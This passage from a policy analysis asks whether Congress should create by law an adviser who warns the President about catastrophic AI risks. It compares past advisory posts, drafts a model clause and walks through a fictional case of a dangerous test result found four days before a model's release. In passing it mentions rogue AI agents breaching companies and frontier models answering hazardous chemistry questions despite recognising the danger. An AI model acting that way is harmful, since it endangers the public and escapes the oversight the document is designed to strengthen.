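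Congress often requires officials to send it reports, or lets them make recommendations, without White House review. The executive branch objects most strongly to recommendations for new laws, because the Constitution has the President recommend measures that "he shall judge necessary and expedient". A requirement to report facts about dangerous models is easier to defend under the Constitution than permission to recommend banning them without review. In practice, the President can get around laws that bypass review by ordering the adviser to submit drafts first, as Bush's FEMA instruction shows.

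Congress cannot enforce a duty to hear the adviser, however it words the law. It can come closest by attaching conditions when it gives the President a new power. Under a 1962 trade law, the President may restrict imports on national security grounds only after the Secretary of Commerce has investigated and reported. Importers have gone to court over whether presidents followed this procedure. Congress could similarly require an adviser's written opinion before the President uses any emergency power over AI models. A company could then ask a judge to set aside an order issued to it without that opinion.

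## What the cases show and how a designation for AI could be written

Congress can lawfully create an AI adviser, but earlier laws of this kind have had uneven results. The table compares five American advisers with two foreign ones. Only the British post has no basis in statute.

| Feature | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | FEMA Administrator | WMD coordinator | National Cyber Director | Pandemic director | Israel's National Security Staff | UK Chief Scientific Adviser |
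|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | 1986 law, existing post | 2006 law, existing post | 2007 law, new post | 2021 law, new post | 2022 law, new post | 2008 law, existing staff | Convention since 1964 |
| Place | Defense Department | Homeland Security Department | Executive Office of the President | Executive Office of the President | Executive Office of the President | Prime minister's office | Government Office for Science |
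| Who appoints | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | President alone | Prime minister | Government |
| Subject of advice | Military matters | Emergency management | Spread and terrorist use of WMD | Coordination of cybersecurity policy | Pandemics and other biological threats | Foreign and security policy | All scientific questions |
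| Top-level meetings | By invitation, now regular | No right to attend the NSC | By invitation until 2016 | By invitation | Seat on the NSC | Entitled to an invitation | Usually chairs SAGE |
| Information | Defense Department's | FEMA's own | No stated right | Sees departments' budget proposals | Agencies may share, but need not | Everything the job requires, in law | Network of departmental advisers |
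| Legislature | May make recommendations | May make recommendations | Annual report | Annual reports | Report every two years | Strategy, since 2025 | No legal duty |
| Staff and money | Large military staff | About 20,000 people | No money in the section | A few dozen people | 15 people in 2024 | Own staff | Small civil service unit |
| Removal and vacancy | At will, with notice to Congress | No protection, no deadline | Deputy stands in, no deadline | At will, no deadline | No stand-in, no deadline | Prime minister can remove the head | No legal rule |
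| Filled? | Yes | No confirmed head for over 18 months to August 2026 | Apparently never | Confirmed director for about 48 of 70 months | Leader for about 22 of 47 months | Yes, at times by acting heads | Yes |
| Consulted? | Attends NSC meetings | Unclear | Nobody to consult | Sometimes | Active under Biden, unclear since | Sometimes | Often in 2020, but not always |
| In being five years later? | Yes | Yes | In law only | Yes | Too early | Yes | Yes |

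### Patterns and their limits

Laws have been much better at preserving these posts than at keeping them filled. Presidents always want a Chairman, because they need a senior officer to advise them on the armed forces, but each of the other four American posts has lacked a proper holder for months or years. Senate confirmation explains some of the gaps. Henry Hogue, a Congressional Research Service analyst, notes in a text published by the National Academies that scholars have criticised the length of the appointment process, particularly when a new president takes over, and have questioned the burden of financial disclosure. But the pandemic director needs no Senate vote, and that office has lacked a leader for more than half of its existence, so whether the President wants the advice seems to matter more than the confirmation process.

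Leaders have also bypassed advisers who were in office, as Netanyahu did with his security staff over the flotilla and Trump did with Sean Cairncross over the AI order. In both cases the leader decided in conversations the adviser did not attend, and the adviser's legal title made no difference.

A vacancy disrupts the work less when the law gives duties to a whole committee, as Britain's climate law does, than when it gives them to a single director. Britain's law is also the only one of these to put a firm duty on those who receive the advice, requiring ministers to reply by a fixed date.

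A handful of cases cannot prove that any of these features caused the results. Congress mostly legislated after something had gone wrong, so it chose subjects that presidents were already neglecting. The long gaps at FEMA and the pandemic office both came in Trump's second term, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Successful warnings may also be missing from the record, because if an adviser privately persuaded a president to act and nothing terrible happened, few people outside the White House would hear of it.

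### Research on White House czars

If Congress does nothing, presidents will probably keep appointing czars. In 1937 a committee set up by Franklin Roosevelt proposed that he hire perhaps six assistants with "a passion for anonymity" and no power to give orders. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 review describes a 1942 newspaper cartoon in which his czars of prices, production and ships squeeze onto one throne and wonder where the new economic czar will sit.

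According to one scholar quoted in the review, czars appeal to presidents under public pressure because a president can name one immediately, without a Senate vote, and appear to have taken charge. This explanation fits the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced after weeks of alarm about AI.

Scholars have mostly been unimpressed by the results. Another writer in the review concluded that czars generally fail to solve the problem, confuse lines of authority and demoralise the officials who keep the legal responsibility. Vaughn and Villalobos (2012), in *The Policy Czar Debate*, found as many successes as failures under Obama, but still thought that the political and organisational drawbacks outweighed the benefits and that appointing high-profile czars was no longer practical. Presidents have kept appointing them, and Trump has named two for AI alone. One reason, according to Vaughn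 (2015) in *Czars in the White House*, is that the public expects strong leadership on problems that no single department or committee controls.

These studies are mainly about whether czars solved problems, which is a harder test than whether somebody warned the President in time. They are a good reason not to put an AI adviser in charge of the government's whole response, but they are much less relevant to a duty to warn.

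Congress has tried to stop presidents from using a different job title to avoid a Senate vote. Testimony from the Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 law, written for the State Department, that requires Senate confirmation for any special envoy, coordinator, adviser or similar official, "regardless of title", who would exercise significant authority. Similar wording would not have covered Gary Samore, who advised and coordinated but could not make binding decisions, and it would not cover an AI czar with the same job.

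### Arguments for a statute

A law would keep the duty to warn in place when presidents change. Without one, arrangements for AI have changed quickly. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, the Commerce Department's testing centre hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of models.

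A statute would probably not have kept either director in office, since the pandemic office had a statute and still lost all its staff. But it would at least leave the next president a post to fill, with duties already written into law.

Agencies and companies also need to know whom to warn. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House settled its testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House did not publish the framework, so an engineer with a worrying result cannot check it to find out whom to tell. Trump publicly named an official when he appointed Clayton, which he could do without Congress. But a name in an announcement goes out of date when the job ends, which for Clayton could be in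 February.

Presidential aides have testified to Congress without Senate confirmation, though supporters of confirmation argue that it secures testimony. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Testimony of Presidential Advisers (CRS)* describes a 2004 review in which Harold Relyea identified dozens of cases of presidential advisers appearing after Congress summoned them. But the Justice Department maintains that a president's closest aides may refuse, and a committee that needs an answer about an AI model within a week cannot wait for a court to decide.

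Creating an office by law does not ensure that it is well funded. Congress can fund an office it has created, but the law that created the WMD coordinator provided no money, and Congress has let the cyber director's budget shrink. Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart is established by statute, yet the British one has far more money.

A statute could also settle which ethics rules apply to the adviser. The Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President* distinguishes full-time employees, outsiders with formal temporary appointments, and informal personal advisers. Informal advisers are generally not government employees, so most conflict-of-interest rules do not apply to them. If a president asks friends in the AI industry whether a model is dangerous, those friends may stand to lose money if it is.

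### Arguments for leaving the choice to the President

Presidents listen to people they trust, and Congress cannot create that trust by law. One writer quoted in the 2014 review compares a president's special assistants to the personal staff of a member of Congress, and argues that requiring the Senate to vote on them would intrude on the President's right to take advice from whomever he likes. A law that adds one adviser does not limit that right, because the President can still consult anyone else. A more likely problem is that the statutory adviser becomes one more person the President avoids. The historian Arthur Schlesinger thought that a growing staff acted as a "shock absorber" between the President and the facts. A short written warning addressed to the President would at least pass through fewer people before reaching him.

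Presidents can also move faster than Congress, as Trump did with the Force. This is a reason not to wait for a law before acting, but presidential action is compatible with having a statutory adviser. Trump could have announced the Force just as quickly if such an adviser had already been in office.

The need to reorganise as AI changes is a more serious objection. Congress is slow to abolish posts that are no longer needed. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would abolish the intelligence agencies' chief data officer, their innovation unit and a council of department heads, and would remove from the statute a climate security council whose authority has already expired. Each change needs a new law because an earlier law created the post or body. A law that fixed which department tests models could be out of date within a year.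 A duty to warn the President should last longer, because it does not depend on who does the testing.

Duplication is another problem, as the cyber director and the NSC's cyber staff found under Biden. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a working group on AI and national security instead of a new office. The science office and the NSC would lead the group jointly, and it would report regularly to Congress. The report also recommends that the government plan in advance for AI emergencies. This would be cheap and quick, but neither leader would be solely responsible for telling the President, a weakness the June 2026 order shares.

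Together, the replies justify a narrow law that specifies who must warn the President and leaves the rest of AI policy as flexible as it is now.

### Whom Congress could designate

The table judges four existing officials and a new post.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Conflicts of mission | Coverage of AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director | Strong on hacking, thin elsewhere | Legal duty to advise the President and both councils | Modest, but daily cyberattacks compete for time | AI-assisted hacking and theft of models |
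| Director of National Intelligence | Strong on foreign programmes | Best of the five, with regular NSC attendance | Serious while the Director also leads the race for AI | Mostly foreign threats |
| Head of CAISSI | Strongest civilian testers, but few of them | Poor, through the Commerce Department | Needs companies' goodwill | Broad |
| Director of the science office | Broad, without a laboratory | Legal duty to advise the President; the NSC only on request | Serious, because the office promotes AI | All technology in principle |
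| New post | Depends on hiring | Depends on the law | None, if the law keeps the job narrow | Whatever the law lists |

The Director of National Intelligence has the best access. Financial Express notes that Jay Clayton, the current Director, is not an AI researcher, though he helped to set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. His main difficulty is his job as chair of the Super Intelligence Force. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reports that this job puts him in charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, which is an odd task for an intelligence chief. He also told CNBC in September that no American should think a pause in development was "a good strategy", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), an NPR report. He may be right about a general pause, but a President who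 asked him whether to stop a particular model would be asking someone already committed to speed. A section of the Senate's intelligence bill denies the Director police, subpoena and law enforcement powers, so a Director could not subpoena test results from an American company.

CAISSI has the opposite problem. Its staff know more about models than almost anyone else in the civilian government, and the Center for a New American Security report would make it the lead agency on AI risks. In October it and Scale AI produced a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test, and in most cases they answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A House committee advanced a bill on 25 June that would put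 the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The House Science Committee's text would have the centre evaluate models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only under voluntary agreements.

The centre's access is already changing informally. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked its staff to report to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute the findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to Trump could bring prominence and money. Both could happen, and a formal duty to send results to a named adviser would be safer than an unwritten arrangement. Making the centre's head the adviser would be a mistake, because the same person would run the tests, interpret them and argue for the centre's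 budget.

The director of the science office already has a legal duty to advise the President, and a short amendment could add AI risk to that duty. But the current director, Michael Kratsios, has been urging Congress to turn the administration's AI framework into legislation, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Set Sights on National AI Legislation by 2027*. He also helps lead a plan to give security agencies enough computing power for advanced AI, as Horizon describes. These roles give him a conflict of mission about as serious as Clayton's.

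Legislators have also considered smaller designations. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals for the annual defence act, includes one to make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for addressing threats from artificial general intelligence. This would cover only one department and would not designate anyone to advise the White House.

A new post is therefore the best choice if it is small. It should have one confirmed official, not the six in Barrett's proposal, and no regulatory work. The serious drawback is that a president may leave the post empty, so the law should give the duty to an existing official whenever that happens. The science office's director is the obvious substitute, despite the conflict of mission, because the Senate has already confirmed the director and the subject falls within the job.

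### A model clause

The text below is an illustration written for this reference. Nobody has introduced it as a bill.

> **Adviser on Artificial Intelligence Risk**
>
> (a) *Duty.* The President shall appoint, with the Senate's consent, an Adviser on Artificial Intelligence Risk in the Executive Office of the President. The Adviser is the principal adviser to the President, the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council on catastrophic risks from AI, including loss of control. The Adviser shall warn the President in writing within 24 hours of finding that such a risk is imminent. The Adviser shall hold no other federal post.
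>
> (b) *Meetings.* The Adviser shall attend any meeting of either Council or its committees that considers such a risk, unless the President directs otherwise in writing.
>
> (c) *Information.* An agency that receives a test result or incident report indicating such a risk shall send it to the Adviser within 12 hours, despite any confidentiality agreement. The Adviser shall protect trade secrets.
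>
> (d) *Dissent.* If the head of CAISSI, the Director of the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director or the pandemic director disagrees in writing with the Adviser, the Adviser shall give the President both views together.
>
> (e) *Vacancy.* While the office is vacant, the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy shall perform these duties. The President shall notify Congress of a vacancy within five days, with the reasons for any removal, and shall report every 60 days until making a nomination.
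>
> (f) *Response.* Within seven days of a warning, the President or an official whom the President names shall record in writing what the government will do and why. Every three months the Adviser shall tell the congressional intelligence committees how many warnings and responses there have been.
>
> (g) *Review.* Every three years the Government Accountability Office shall report to Congress on whether officials have complied with this section and whether Congress should change it.

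The duty in (a) is deliberately narrow. "Catastrophic risk" could be defined as in the FRONTIER Act, which leaves out jobs, trade and competitiveness. A deadline for warnings could produce false alarms, since an adviser will be blamed more for staying silent than for being too cautious. The word "imminent" is meant to limit those false alarms. The ban on holding other posts comes from the WMD law and would stop a president from giving the job to someone who already runs an agency, as Clayton does.

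Paragraph (b) makes attendance the default, so a president can exclude the Adviser only by signing a document. In February 2017, after Trump reorganised the NSC, six senators introduced a stricter bill that would have fixed its permanent members in law and required Senate confirmation for all of them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Congress has not adopted that rule, and the pandemic director has a seat without confirmation. An absolute right to attend might also be open to constitutional challenge.

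Paragraph (c) covers only what agencies already have. It would remove the worry that a voluntary agreement with a company forbids one office to share information with another, but it would not require any company to hand over a model. Egan and colleagues suggest that the government prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system fails, and Congress could ask for that plan in the same bill.

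The dissent rule is modeled on the one for the Joint Chiefs. Specialists disagree about AI, and so do the two people Trump has called on most. Clayton opposes a pause, while Sacks has supported the idea of a slowdown and told company leaders that they do not need anyone's permission for one, KUNR reported. A President who hears only one of them might mistake that view for a consensus. The list of dissenters is short so that the Adviser does not spend too much time forwarding dissents.

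Under (e), the science office's director would take on the duty the day the law passed, before the President had nominated anyone. The WMD law made a deputy the substitute, but Bush never appointed one. The 2014 review mentions a scholar who wanted the Senate to approve senior White House staff, but only from January 2017, so that Congress would not be thinking about the president then in office. A similar delay might make a law on an AI adviser easier to pass, but without a substitute, nobody would hold the duty for two years.

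The written response in (f) is borrowed from the British climate law, but the deadline is much shorter and the response would not be published. Congress would learn the number of warnings but not their contents, which protects secrets and the President's confidential advice. A president could comply with one line saying that the government will take no action, though an official would still have to write and sign it. A president might also object that Congress cannot demand even that.

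Paragraph (g) sets a review date but no expiry date, so that the duty to warn about AI does not lapse if Congress fails to renew it, whether by accident or deadlock. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a major surveillance law lapsed on 12 June after Congress had repeatedly failed to agree on renewing it.

### A dangerous test result four days before release

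Suppose a fictional company, Northmere, plans to release a model at 9 a.m. on a Monday and has given CAISSI early access under a voluntary agreement. At 9 a.m. on the Thursday before, a tester finds that the model can coach a beginner through problems that normally stop untrained people from producing a dangerous pathogen. The story below first follows the warning under the rules of late 2026.

- **Hour 3.** A second tester repeats the exercise and gets much the same result.
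- **Hour 5.** They tell the acting director, who also runs the parent institute and is in meetings until the evening.
- **Hour 9.** The acting director calls the Commerce Secretary's office and the centre's informal contact at the White House. An aide there asks for a summary by morning.
- **Hour 10.** The centre tells Northmere, whose own test produced milder results. The company asks for the transcripts.
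- **Hour 24.** On Friday morning Commerce lawyers start checking whether the agreement allows other agencies to see the result. The National Security Agency is not concerned, because the model did nothing unusual on the classified cyber benchmark.
- **Hour 33.** The lawyers approve the transfer, and the summary goes to an NSC staff member who has left for the weekend.
- **Hour 52.** The staff member reads it on Saturday afternoon and calls the Super Intelligence Force.
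- **Hour 60.** An official from the Force calls Northmere, which offers to add a filter and keeps its release date.
- **Hour 96.** Northmere releases the model. Nobody has told the President.

Nobody in this version has broken a rule. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, where an earlier draft allowed up to 90, and rules out compulsory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The story could also go much better without any new law. If the acting director knew Clayton well and called him at hour 5, Trump might hear that evening. Alarmed officials can act quickly and forcefully. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third to vetted partners, as Lau and colleagues describe.

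With the model clause in force, the first five hours are the same.

- **Hour 6.** The centre sends the result to the Adviser, as (c) requires. The lawyers have nothing to decide, because the clause overrides the agreement.
- **Hour 8.** The Adviser calls Northmere and asks biologists at a national laboratory to examine the transcripts overnight.
- **Hour 20.** The biologists think the result is real. The pandemic director disagrees in writing, arguing that published manuals already give most of the same help.
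- **Hour 23.** The Adviser sends the President a one-page warning with the pandemic director's dissent attached.
- **Hour 30.** The Principals Committee meets on Friday afternoon with the Adviser present. Its members discuss asking for a delay, using export controls or accepting the filter.
- **Hour 34.** The President asks Northmere to wait two weeks, and the company agrees.
- **Day 8.** An official records the decision and the reasons for it.

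The President could also have read both views and let the release go ahead. That might have been the right decision if the pandemic director was correct about the manuals and the delay would have deprived Northmere's customers of something useful. The clause would have brought the question to the President about three days before the release and left a dated record that a committee could ask about later.

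If the Adviser's post had been empty, the result would have gone to the science office's director at hour 6. A director who had spent the year promoting AI might have taken longer to write the warning, but would have had the same 24 hours after deciding that the danger was imminent. If Northmere had refused to let CAISSI test the model, there would have been no result to send.
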